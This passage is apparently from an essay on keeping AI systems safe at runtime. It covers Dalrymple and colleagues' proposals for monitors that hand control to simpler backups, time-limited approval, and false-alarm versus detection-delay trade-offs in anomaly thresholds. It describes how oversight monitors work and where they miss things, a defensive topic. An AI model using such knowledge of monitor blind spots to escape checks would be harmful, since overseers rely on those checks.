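Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the world model's predictions start to fail, a backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Just switching it off may be unsafe, for example when it is driving a car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must stop or enter a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Safety is easier to verify over a shorter period, which also gives the system less time to assemble something new.

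Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires choosing how large a departure from the expected should trigger an alert. Wang (2025) reports in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* that most existing detection methods use rules of thumb that work well in practice but lack formal guarantees.

Suppose a monitor checks a room's temperature every minute, and the readings normally scatter around the prediction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. If the alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than one degree from the prediction, it will give about 65 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to two degrees reduces this to about one every 11 days, but the alarm then takes around 44 minutes on average to detect a lasting shift of one degree.

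That delay hardly matters in a heated room. Once the alarm goes off, the landlord can also use data from the new mechanism in operation to correct the model. Monitoring is much less useful when the harm is sudden or permanent.

It can also miss a mechanism that doesn't yet show up in the records, like the fines in the town where nobody dared to light a fire. Tests can reveal such a mechanism, as warming a thermostat's sensor shows whether the heater responds, but someone has to think of the right test.

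The backup also must not depend on the assumption that just failed. Ariane 5's second navigation unit failed too because it ran the same software as the first. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has a simpler specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. A car needs to predict much less about other drivers to slow down and pull over than to overtake them.
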